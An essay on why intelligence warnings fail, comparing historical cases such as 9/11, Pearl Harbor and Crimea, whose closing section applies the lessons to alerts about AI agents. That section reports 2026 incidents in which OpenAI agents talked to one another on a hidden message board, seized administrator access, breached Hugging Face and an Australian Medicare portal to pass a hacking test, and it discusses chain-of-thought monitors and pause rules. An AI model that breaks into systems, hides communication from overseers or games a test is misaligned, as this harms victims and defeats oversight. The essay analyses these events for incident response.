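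The 2004 Act reflects these differences. It required the president to issue guidelines on sharing terrorism information within 270 days and to send Congress a plan within a year, and it set aside $20 million a year for two years. Officials can measure progress on sharing by counting connected databases, but it is much harder to measure whether anyone feels responsible for a partly identified man in Yemen.

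More sharing can even make follow-up harder. The 9/11 Commission reported that by 2004 officials anxious not to repeat the mistakes of 2001 were circulating almost every reported threat, however dubious, and that some went to the president. Adding recipients makes it more likely that someone will spot a connection, but also easier for each reader to assume that someone else will deal with it. Several analysts in the Abdulmutallab case said that they had struggled to search so much material on top of their daily work. The Senate committee recommended widening access to some counterterrorism intelligence further, but a review panel led by John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, disagreed.

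President Obama's response in January 2010 mainly assigned responsibilities. In the *Presidential Memorandum Regarding 12/25/2009 Attempted Terrorist Attack*, he ordered the NCTC to set up a process for pursuing threat reports "thoroughly and exhaustively" and for identifying what other agencies should do about them. He told the DNI to clarify who was responsible for which analysis. He also made his counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, accountable for progress on the corrections, with monthly reports due. The order left the NCTC's authority largely unchanged, since the center could identify what the FBI or the State Department should do but could not do it for them.

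In the most prominent recent official judgment of the arrangement, Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, called her office bloated and inefficient in August 2025 and announced plans to shrink it by more than 40%. Congress has kept the 2004 Act in force and amended it as recently as December 2025. A smaller office might have clearer duties, but following up weak leads takes people, and in 2009 the NCTC had too few assigned to the threat that got through.

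## What warnings that led to action had in common

Flight 253 became a case study because the bomber got onto the plane. Most of the famous warning cases similarly entered the literature because nobody prevented an attack, which makes it hard to say what caused the failures. Inquiries into disasters regularly find scattered reports, rival agencies and distracted leaders. Burkett's objection to blaming the CIA's culture applies to these findings too, because the same faults may have been present when the government stopped an attack. James Wirtz, a political scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, notes in an essay for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, that critics fault his field for explaining failure while ignoring what leads to success.

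Suppose, using invented numbers, that agencies withheld an important report from each other in 18 of 20 disasters and in 90 of the 100 plots they stopped. The rate is 90% in both groups, so more sharing might change little. Investigators who read only the files on the 20 disasters could not discover this, and might blame the withholding too much.

*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) describes an attack that was prevented despite poor coordination between the FBI and the New York police. In September 2009 Najibullah Zazi, an airport shuttle driver who had trained with al Qaeda, drove from Colorado to New York to blow himself up on the subway. FBI agents were following him. New York police officers, without telling the FBI, asked a Queens imam about the case, and the imam tipped Zazi off by telephone. The FBI was listening to Zazi's calls, so it learned of the leak and quickly arrested him.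 If the bombs had gone off, an official inquiry would probably have examined the lack of coordination at length.

### Pearl Harbor and Midway

Dahl's 2013 book, *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, compares failures with successes. He theorizes that leaders act on a warning when it is precise enough to guide action and they are receptive to it. His main comparison is between Pearl Harbor and the June 1942 Battle of Midway.

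After Pearl Harbor, the Navy's codebreakers in Hawaii worked night and day on Japan's main naval code, JN-25. Their chief, Joseph Rochefort, felt personally responsible for missing the attack, according to the National WWII Museum. *The Battle of Midway Five Intelligence Takeaways for Today* (2025), from the website Station Hypo, notes that the codebreakers could read only a small part of what they intercepted. Even so, by spring they were issuing daily assessments that pointed to a large operation in the central Pacific and the Aleutians. They reconstructed the grid on Japan's maps and concluded that the target, "AF," was Midway.

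Some officers in Washington doubted that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway. The Navy therefore had Midway report by unencrypted radio that its water plant had broken down, and a Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who now commanded the Pacific Fleet, sent three aircraft carriers to wait near the island. The Americans sank four of the carriers that had attacked Pearl Harbor and lost one of their own.

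Reviewers disagree about which of Dahl's conditions was missing at Pearl Harbor. Burkett reads him as blaming a lack of specific intelligence. According to *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, a retired Air Force colonel's review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Dahl found that information was available before both Pearl Harbor and Midway, but that only the commanders before Midway were ready to accept it. A second review in the same journal says that both conditions were present at Midway.

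If the second reviewer is right, the comparison cannot show which condition mattered more, because both changed between December and June. Another change was that the two countries were at war by 1942, as Betts pointed out when Levite made the same comparison. Dahl tests his argument on nine more cases, from the Korean War to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, but the second reviewer calls that analysis cursory.

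*Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, Dahl's 2008 policy brief for the Belfer Center, offers a better-matched pair of cases from New York. Islamist extremists bombed the World Trade Center in February 1993. A few months later, the FBI arrested another group in Queens as they mixed fuel and fertilizer in steel drums for the "Day of Terror" plot, a plan to bomb the United Nations headquarters, two road tunnels and other landmarks. The same agencies missed the first plot and caught the second, so reorganization cannot explain the difference. Dahl thinks the first attack led the police to look for similar groups and made senior officials listen to what they found.

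The informant, Emad Salem, had reported on this circle until 1992, when the FBI let him go after a dispute over whether he would wear a recording device. It took him back after the bombing. The FBI could therefore have had specific intelligence before the bombing if it had wanted it more.

Both successes came within months of a disaster. If leaders become receptive only after a disaster, Dahl's second condition is little help in preventing the first one.

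### What stopped 176 plots

Dahl also collected every unsuccessful plot against American targets that he could find in open sources from 1987 to October 2010, leaving out Iraq and Afghanistan. He counted a plot as unsuccessful if nobody carried it out, or if the attack killed none of its intended victims and did no significant damage. He found 176, of which 103 were mainly domestic.

The plotters called off nine plots and bungled 15 attempts, including the one on Flight 253. In 24 cases the sources were too thin or contradictory to show what happened. Other people stopped the remaining 128. The table gives Dahl's count of what helped to stop them, with some plots appearing in more than one row.

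| What helped to stop the plot | Domestic (of 89) | Overseas (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents and tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
| Intercepted calls, emails or online posts | 11 | 6 |
| Chance encounters with police or border officials | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence or security operations overseas | 7 | 22 |
| Interrogation of prisoners | 7 | 4 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| Public threats by the plotters | 5 | 0 |

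Informants, undercover agents or tips helped in about three-quarters of the domestic cases. Dahl concludes that officials usually prevent an attack after someone tells them quite precisely what the plotters are doing, and rarely by piecing together subtle clues. He therefore expected little from the reforms that followed September 11 and Flight 253, which tried to help analysts connect reports the government already had. He thought the government had probably not yet collected the intelligence needed to stop the next attack.

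The plot against Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey, is typical. In January 2006 some men took a videotape to an electronics store to have it copied. On the tape, a clerk saw them chanting and firing what looked like automatic rifles. He was unsure whether it was serious, and decided "that's not my job or decision to make." The next day he told his managers and called the police, who sent the video to state officials, who sent it to the FBI. The FBI placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months, then made arrests when two of the men tried to buy machine guns. Someone who thinks a decision is not his could just as easily say nothing, but the clerk and each office that handled the tape after him knew whose decision it was.

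Dahl admits that his list has the reverse of the usual selection problem because it contains only failed plots. It therefore cannot show whether tips and informants were also present when attacks succeeded. They sometimes were, as when an informant housed the September 11 hijackers Mihdhar and Hazmi.

Longer lists of failed plots do not solve this. Dahl's book lists 227, and his *Assessing Effectiveness Department Homeland Security 20 Years After 9/11* counts 230 in the United States since 2001, 28 of them directed by foreign terrorist organizations. Stanford FSI's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* describes a more suitable design, which compares attacks that succeeded with those that failed or were foiled. It covers 121 jihadist plots in the United States and 314 in allied countries between 1993 and 2017.

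Dahl's list also includes plots that might never have led to an attack. Six men from Lackawanna, New York, had trained at an al Qaeda camp, but they were not planning an attack when the FBI arrested them. Researchers at Syracuse University found that only about one in five international terrorism cases in the five years after September 11 ended in a conviction.

### Does specificity cause action?

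Careless plotters, such as those who hand their training video to a store clerk, generate more specific warnings and are easier to arrest than careful ones. Specific warnings could therefore accompany successful action even if officials ignored how specific a warning was. Dahl himself wrote in 2008 that none of the recently foiled plots represented al Qaeda's "first team."

Still, there is good reason to think that specificity does cause action. A specific warning can raise the estimated probability of an attack, and it also lowers the action threshold by making the response cheaper and more effective. Suppose an attack would cause a loss of 50 units. Guarding every airport might cost 2 units and prevent a fifth of the loss, which gives a threshold of 2/10, or 20%. Watching six known men might cost 0.1 units and prevent four-fifths of the loss, which gives a threshold of 0.1/40, or 0.25%.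 An official who believed both warnings equally could sensibly act on the specific one and ignore the general one.

Following up a warning can also make it more specific. The Fort Dix video showed no date or target, and investigators learned what the men intended only by following it up. The Lackawanna case began with an unsigned letter saying that terrorists had come to recruit young Yemeni men. At Midway, the message about the water plant strengthened an already strong suspicion. In all three cases, somebody took an easy next step on a vague warning and got a specific one. Dahl's data describe these cases as they looked at the end, when the evidence was strongest. The March 2000 cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles was arguably more specific than the Fort Dix video, since it named a man and a city, but nobody followed it up.

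Officials sometimes act on warnings that lack specifics. Americans overseas did so in the summer of 2001 because they had procedures for it. The Strategic Studies Quarterly reviewer suggests that recipients also differ in their tolerance for uncertainty. Military commanders are used to it and may accept incomplete intelligence from a source they trust, while law enforcement officers often set ambiguous information aside because they are building a case for court. This may help explain why the Navy responded that summer and most FBI field offices did not.

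Burkett objects that Dahl holds the intelligence services responsible even when leaders refuse to listen, because Dahl assumes the warning must have lacked clarity or detail. Dahl concedes that he may be "setting the bar too high," but replies that a surprise attack does as much harm whether or not the analysts were right. That is a fair reason to want better warnings, but Dahl's assumption makes his theory hard to refute, because anyone can say after the event that a rejected warning was not specific enough. To test the theory properly, someone would have to rate each warning's specificity before learning whether leaders acted on it.

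### The millennium alert

In December 1999 the United States mobilized at home against al Qaeda. Jordan arrested 16 people, two of them American citizens, who were planning bombings there. On 14 December a customs officer at Port Angeles, Washington, became suspicious of Ahmed Ressam, who was arriving by ferry from Canada with explosives in his car for an attack on Los Angeles airport.

The 9/11 Commission reported that the FBI, which usually shared almost nothing, shared information freely over the next few weeks. Intelligence reached airport managers and local police departments that had not seen such material before and would not see it again before September 11. Senior officials and leaders of Congress gave the threat frequent attention. Ressam's arrest dominated television news for a week, and calls from the public swamped FBI field offices.

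The Commission offered two explanations. People were already on edge because many feared that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000, and the arrests made the threat concrete. Even a police chief who had never read an intelligence report could tell officers to look for another man with a car full of explosives. The reports from the summer of 2001 were mostly secret and named nobody local officers could look for.

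Both of Dahl's conditions held, but the specific evidence came partly from luck. Dahl codes Ressam's arrest as a chance encounter. If that is right, the warnings contributed little to the arrest, which then made people take them much more seriously. The alert also had less effect on events than it seemed to at the time. In early January 2000, al Qaeda tried to attack the American destroyer USS *The Sullivans* in Yemen, but the attackers' boat sank under the weight of its explosives. American officials learned of the attempt only much later.

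Attention fell quickly after the new year. The Commission wrote that the government relaxed and that counterterrorism again became the work of a few specialists. Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles on 15 January. In October al Qaeda repeated its failed attack, using the same method in the same harbour, and this time hit the *Cole*. The mobilization had depended on a date and a news story, and once both had passed, no standing arrangement kept the reports going to airports and police departments.

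### Warning as persuasion

Leaders' receptivity also depends on who is warning them. In their 2020 book *Warning about War*, Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto treat a warning as an attempt to persuade. The recipient has to notice it, believe it and conclude that it calls for action, and the warner can be good or bad at achieving each of these. They think scholars have been too quick to blame leaders' lack of political will, an explanation that goes back at least to George and Holl. In their account, the outcome also depends on the type of conflict, the politics of the moment and the relationship between the warner and the recipient.

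Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014 shows why that relationship matters. Ikani, drawing partly on the book, describes several warnings inside the European Union. In October 2013 the EU's delegation in Moscow warned that Russia might use Crimea to respond if Ukraine signed an agreement with the Union. In January and February the EU consulate in Crimea reported troop movements. The foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden, Radoslaw Sikorski and Carl Bildt, warned their colleagues for months, but other officials regarded them as hawks on Russia and dismissed their warnings as paranoid or politically motivated.

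The discount had some logic, because a minister who always warns about Russia gives his colleagues little new information when he does it again. Stalin treated Churchill's warning the same way. But that reasoning applied only to the ministers' opinions. The consulate's reports of troop movements did not depend on anyone's view of Russia and deserved separate consideration. Someone known for raising alarms may therefore do better to present evidence that sceptics can check, or to find a messenger they have less reason to distrust.

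It is hard to tell how much the messengers' reputation mattered in this case. Italy, Germany, Greece and Cyprus had economic ties with Russia, which made the warning inconvenient as well as suspect. Disbelief was also widespread among people with no such ties. In a poll of 905 international relations scholars on the eve of the intervention, only 14% thought Russia would send in its forces. Sikorski's later interviews also supply some of the evidence, and he has an obvious reason to remember his warnings as clear.

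### Grading a warning

Ikani's alternative to calling a case a success or a failure is to grade it separately on three dimensions. The analytical dimension is whether the threat assessment was accurate and timely. The process dimension is whether the warning reached people who could act. The political dimension is how receptive those people were. Each has five grades, from full success to complete failure, with near success, moderate success or failure, and significant failure in between. She applies them to three cases:

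| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| The EU before the annexation of Crimea | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

In the 2016 case, Dutch intelligence had broken into a Russian hacking group's network and a security camera in its corridor. The Dutch told the NSA in 2015 about the group's attack on the Democratic National Committee, and the NSA told the FBI. That September, an FBI agent called the committee's switchboard and asked for its cybersecurity team. It had none, so the operator put him through to a help desk. The employee who later took his call was not sure he really worked for the FBI, and wrote a short memo that alarmed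 nobody. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and WikiLeaks published 20,000 of its emails in July.

This warning named the attacker and the victim, and a later one identified a particular computer that was sending information to Russia. The warning was about as specific as Dahl could ask for, but it was nobody's job to receive it. If an inquiry had called the case an intelligence failure, reformers might have tried to improve the intelligence work, which had succeeded.

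The grades are less useful for judging whether anyone was safer. A full success on one dimension may protect nobody if another fails, as it did here, and Ikani has no rule for combining the three. For her top political grade, leaders must accept a warning, consider what to do and have time to do it, but they need not act. That standard is reasonable for an intelligence service, but the mayor below the cracked dam could meet it and still leave everyone in their houses. Ikani does not separately grade whether the task was assigned or carried out. She lists unclear responsibility only as a possible reason for a low political grade.

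### Agreeing on the response beforehand

Davis (2003), who had worked for the CIA since 1956, argued that warning should be a job for the whole government. In his reading, analysts gave strategic warning before September 11 and policymakers believed it, but the government did not take protective measures to match. He called this "inconvenient warning," because leaders lacked the commitment they might have felt if they had reached the judgment themselves, and were unwilling to accept the political and economic consequences of acting.

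Davis therefore wanted policymakers to take part in every step. They would help choose the topics, starting with what worried them most, and help select and monitor the signs of danger. When a sign appeared, they would recognize their own reasoning in the warning. Analysts would assess the costs and benefits of possible responses but leave the choice to the policymakers. This would take some training, since Davis recalls a senior CIA official saying that his analysts knew how every government in the world worked except their own.

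Davis also thought the purpose of warning was to limit damage, and that this mattered more than predicting correctly. A homeowner who doesn't know when a burglar will come can still install lights, good locks and an alarm.

Wirtz argues in his essay for Centrum Balticum that, before a crisis, intelligence officers and officials should agree on who will receive a warning, who will recognize it as one and who will act on it. They should also build trust by explaining to each other what intelligence can do and what the strategy requires. In Wirtz's view, the strategy should not assume more notice than intelligence can give, and officials should expect a general report that an opponent is becoming readier to fight, because predictions of a specific event are rare.

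Davis's plan mainly addresses leaders' reluctance to act on a warning they already believe, while Wirtz's addresses the lack of anyone responsible for the warning. Davis's plan is riskier. Leaders who choose the topics are likely to choose dangers they already fear, which could reinforce the "poverty of expectations" that Schelling saw before Pearl Harbor. They may also press analysts for convenient answers. Davis acknowledges that professionals in Washington did not always keep to their roles over Vietnam in the 1960s and Central America in the 1980s, but his safeguard is little more than a call for leaders to tolerate no abuses.

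His model was Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, where policy officials and intelligence officers write assessments together, though he admitted he might be romanticizing it. Four months before his paper appeared, the British government had published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that drew heavily on the committee's work and proved badly wrong.

Wirtz's proposal would not change the analysis and would cost very little. The evidence for it is indirect. Americans overseas in 2001 had procedures for responding to a warning and used them. The Democratic National Committee had no one to take the FBI's call. Neither man compares governments that planned this way with those that did not.

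### Ukraine in 2022

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American intelligence agencies described the coming attack "in extraordinary detail," a phrase Ikani quotes. The Biden administration accepted the warning, and she counts this as a success even though the invasion went ahead. The French and German governments remained unconvinced. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the Russians attacked and had a difficult journey out by road. The doubters remembered that American intelligence had been wrong about Iraq and that the fall of Kabul had surprised the US government only months earlier. A French insider said his colleagues thought American intelligence was prone to political manipulation.

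Ukraine's own government was also slow to prepare openly. President Volodymyr Zelensky later told the *Washington Post* that a public alarm would have cost the economy $7 billion a month. But his forces dispersed aircraft and air-defence units shortly before the attack, which protected many of them without alarming the public.

The case supports Dahl's view that a specific warning is not enough without a receptive audience, because several governments heard much the same warning and responded differently. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Washington was more willing to share its conclusions than its sources, which left the allies with less evidence. Believing the warning also required the least sacrifice from the United States, which did not have to call up its population or give up Russian gas.

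### Israel in October 2023

Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 looks closer to Pearl Harbor and 1973. Intelligence officers reportedly dismissed the attack plan, but that was only part of the problem. The Israeli army's own inquiry, published in February 2025, found that commanders had believed Hamas was deterred and had expected a warning if that changed. They had not prepared for a large surprise assault. The night before the attack, officers noticed that people in Gaza had activated Israeli SIM cards, as they had done before without attacking. Senior commanders conferred in the early hours, found innocent explanations and sent no large reinforcements.

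Wirtz's advice on strategy fits this case well. As in 1973, Israel had built its border defence around a warning that its intelligence services could not guarantee. With few troops on the border and no plan for an assault on that scale, even a commander who took the SIM cards seriously at three in the morning could have made only limited preparations by half past six. The political side is less clear because, at the end of 2025, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry, and the army had not examined what ministers did with the warnings they received.

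## What the findings imply for AI warning systems

On-call staff at AI companies are in a similar position to the Israeli officers who discussed SIM cards in the early hours. They decide whether an alert is reason enough to stop a test. Staff at OpenAI faced that decision on Saturday 27 June 2026 and advised that the test could go on. Two weeks later, in the same kind of test, AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task by themselves) broke into another company's systems.

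### Where warnings about AI come from

Developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release and use the results to decide which safeguards each model needs. One of OpenAI's tests, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company runs it with certain safeguards switched off, because a model that refused to try would look less capable than it is. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders inside the company, assesses models' abilities and whether the safeguards are adequate, and makes recommendations to the company's leadership.

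Developers can use capability thresholds to turn test results into requirements. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI set a threshold at the capability of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its models. Whenever a model at least that capable uses tools in training or testing, monitoring software must now read its reasoning. For models in the class of Astra, which OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, the requirement also covers every other use that involves tools. Such a test result is strategic warning, because the developer learns what sort of harm to expect but not when.

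Monitoring a model can give tactical warning. Current models write out their reasoning as they work, in what developers call a chain of thought. A monitor checks this reasoning and the model's actions for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get around security. It can often identify the run, the time and the plan.

Companies also report incidents after they happen, to the victim, the public or a government. Such a report may come too late for the victim, but it's a warning to everyone else if it reaches somebody who can act on it.

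### Who must act, and by when

OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts specifies a trigger, a recipient, a deadline and a response. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page.

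OpenAI has set targets for telling the public about incidents, too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes an email about them from an Australian official, who cites news reports. Incidents "ready for disclosure" should become public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12.

In Australia, a legal duty to report AI incidents was still only a plan in late November 2026. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after an OpenAI agent entered one of its websites. The third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting." EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no duty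 and set no start date, although some headlines announced a new requirement. The government also plans a regulator that could impose penalties, and national standards for how companies should notify it of incidents. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, it is unclear how quickly companies would have to report.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Required response |
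|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule for severe alerts | A monitor flags a grave breach, such as a model crossing a critical security boundary | Safety, security and research staff on call | 30 minutes after the page | Pause the activity unless staff can show that the alert is false |
| OpenAI's disclosure targets | OpenAI finds a security incident | The public | 6 or 12 business days | Publication only |
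| Australia's proposed duty | Misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, perhaps more | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

"Misaligned" behaviour means actions that a model's developers or users did not intend. Of the three rules, only OpenAI's rule for severe alerts requires anyone to reduce the danger, and OpenAI wrote that rule for itself and can change it. Under a duty to report, the warning only goes to another recipient, who may also have no plan for acting on it.

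### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, all to pass ExploitGym. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which it had reported to law enforcement. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it knew that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it but not who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that the company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

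OpenAI's best chances to prevent the attack came in the weeks before the disclosure. The four days between disclosure and identification are the easiest delay to notice, but the attack was already over by then.

In May, agents in training that should have worked alone began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the store as a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test and found them using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed the software store. The next day, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline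 and rebuilt it, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

In the dam example's terms, OpenAI detected the crack three times. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but eight days later the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand that it existed or why communication between agents mattered. This was a failure to convey the warning, even though both groups worked for the same company on the same kind of problem.

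The June decision is harder to classify. The responders knew that the company's own test was causing the activity behind the alert. Because the alert came from a tool that looks for intruders, they may have thought it was a false alarm, but the agents in the test were the danger.

A divide like the one between foreign and domestic intelligence may have contributed. OpenAI's strongest protections against misbehaving models covered its customer products. It also monitored many training runs and most of the coding work that agents did inside the company, but not the tests in which the July attack began. OpenAI later wrote that agents' behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident. A security team could reasonably think a misbehaving model was a matter for researchers, while researchers could think a compromised server was a matter for the security team.

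The repairs of early July closed the routes that responders had found, but the agents still had the same reason to look for new ones. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with impossible tasks kept searching for another way to pass.

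These events are easy to connect in hindsight, as Wohlstetter would have warned. Servers crash for many reasons, and a note in a shared folder is easy to overlook among thousands of test runs. OpenAI's verdict differs slightly between two documents published on the same day. The technical report states that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." The shorter public account uses "should" instead of "could." That word raises the question of fault as well as what was possible, and inquiries since Pearl Harbor have struggled to separate the two.

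Outsiders have investigated only part of what happened. Two staff members of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. But the investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier incidents in training, or how OpenAI investigated and planned to prevent a recurrence. The public account of who knew what in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. After Pearl Harbor, by contrast, a congressional committee could compel officers to testify on such questions.

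Another delay followed the attack. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data. Neither company knew that OpenAI had the missing half of the evidence. An alert at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July set off the investigation that connected the two companies' evidence, but by 14:43 that day agents had read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. If the new 30-minute rule had applied, and a pause had covered the right runs, staff would have stopped the agents about two hours earlier. OpenAI's responders made the link on 20 July, the day they compared notes with Hugging Face, because both companies had found the same stolen credentials.

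### The Medicare files

An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, at about four or five in the morning on 19 June 2026 in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States). It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government institute. It obtained both public and non-public files from the portal, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

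Nobody noticed for weeks. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched the records of billions of earlier agent runs, and by 12 August its security team had documented the breach. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Most of the delay came before anyone in the government could have responded:

| Period | Days | Cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 | Neither OpenAI nor the government had detected the breach |
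| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 | OpenAI knew and had not told the government |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 | Services Australia found the email, confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 | The news travelled to the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute |

OpenAI's 29-day delay resembles a general's wait for unambiguous warning. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform even with partial information." According to HeadTopics, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, so a lack of high-level contact does not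 explain the delay. It is unclear what Altman knew about the breach.

The message went to an inbox that Services Australia kept for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. After the weekend, on the 15th, specialists confirmed that the weakness was real, the agency rated the incident "low" in impact, and executives agreed to take the portal offline that evening. For an ordinary weakness in a statistics website, that is a respectable response.

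But the email contained two warnings. One concerned a faulty server, which Services Australia had the staff, authority and procedures to deal with. The other was that an AI company's agent had broken into a government system without being told to, which Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes as possibly the first known case of its kind. The second warning mattered to every agency with a website, but the cybersecurity team wasn't responsible for dealing with it, and a rating based on the files the agent had seen could not reflect it.

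The minister's office supplied some of what was missing. On 19 September one of its staff asked whether the agency had contacted Australia's AI Safety Institute. The agency had not, because it had been concentrating on the technical problem. The staff member suggested briefing the institute early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised," so fear of blame, which can slow a warning down, sped this one up.

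The recommended duty to report would address only part of the delay. If OpenAI had reported the breach within three days of documenting it, and Services Australia had then taken its usual five days, the portal would have closed after 62 days instead of 88. The largest part of the delay came before OpenAI noticed anything. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have become known without the company's email. A reporting deadline normally runs from discovery, so a company that does not search its records has nothing to report. OpenAI told the inquiry that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its search, a cost that would tempt many companies to search less thoroughly. The duty to report would have to be accompanied by a duty to search or to keep monitors running.

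The government has not publicly explained its own failure to detect the intrusion. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, promised that investigators would examine the failure, but the government released the review's recommendations without its findings.

### One alert, from detection to confirmation

The design choices below are inferences from the historical cases and these two incidents. OpenAI has recently announced versions of several of them, but it is too early to tell whether they work.

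Suppose a company is testing several thousand agents, each of which should work alone. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a monitor flags an agent that has left a file where other agents can read it. The numbers in this example are invented.

The file could mean that agents are beginning to cooperate outside their tasks, or that one agent is keeping notes for itself. OpenAI found that its agents' unauthorized communication usually began with a note that an agent had left as a form of memory. A good indicator has to distinguish between the two explanations. Unusual network traffic would fit either, but a reply from a second agent would be hard to explain as private note-keeping. The company should choose such indicators beforehand, as the four-step method against surprise attack required, and should watch most closely where trouble is most likely. The list of tasks that no model had ever solved would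 have been a useful guide at OpenAI, which could have drawn it up before July.

The duty officer who gets the page needs to know how often such alerts are real. Suppose the company's records show that two of its last 50 severe alerts were real, so this one starts with a 4% chance. She opens the shared folder and sees that another agent has replied, which she judges to be 12 times as likely if the agents are cooperating as if they are not. The odds rise from 1:24 to 12:24, which is a probability of about 33%.

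Outsiders also need the false-alarm rate. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it says it improved those monitors with hindsight from its investigation, and it gives no false-alarm rate in its public account. A monitor that flagged every run would also have caught the attack. METR reports that OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly flagged one in 200 of 20,000 runs, it would send 100 false pages, which would take 50 hours to review at half an hour each. Staff would soon learn to dismiss alerts quickly, and this cry-wolf effect would defeat a 30-minute rule.

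Someone should also go back to a sample of closed alerts after a few weeks to see what the agents did next. An alert like that of 27 June, which staff investigated and decided not to act on, could easily be counted as a false alarm.

By the threshold formula, a 4% chance and a 33% chance call for different steps. Suppose the possible loss is 100 units, most of it to other organizations:

| Step | Extra cost | Extra loss averted | Threshold |
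|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the flagged run and its neighbours | 0.5 | 40 | 1.25% |
| Pause every run that shares the same systems | 3 | 40 | 7.5% |
| Warn outside organizations that may be at risk | 2 | 10 | 20% |

The duty officer should take the first step as soon as the page arrives, before she has worked out what the file means, and the other two once she sees the reply. Without the first step, she would have to choose between stopping everything on a weak alert and doing nothing, and staff facing that choice at two in the morning will usually do nothing.

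She also needs the authority to take each step. If she has to wake the head of research for permission to stop a test that took a month to prepare, she is only passing the warning on. OpenAI has promised to clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Approving a restart deserves as much care as pausing activity. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after it discovered the compromised software store, and within about a day it lost control of the agents again. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* tells organizations to name an executive who is accountable for their AI risks, but somebody on every shift must also be able to stop a run.

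Under the same guidance, boards accept in advance that websites may go down briefly for urgent repairs. This makes it easier to act, or at least reduces the blame for acting. Services Australia's executives, by contrast, had to discuss the effects of taking the portal offline on the day they took it down.

A deadline settles what happens when the evidence stays unclear. Suppose the second agent had not replied, and at half past two the officer still could not tell what the file was for. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the pause would continue because nobody had shown that the alert was false. In June the on-call staff seem to have asked whether they had a reason to stop the test, whereas under the new rule they need a reason to continue it. The rule will help only if "false" is clearly defined. Without a definition, an officer could clear the alert because a real test caused it, repeating the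 June decision while still complying with the rule. The company should therefore write down which explanation she has to rule out, in this case that agents are acting outside their tasks.

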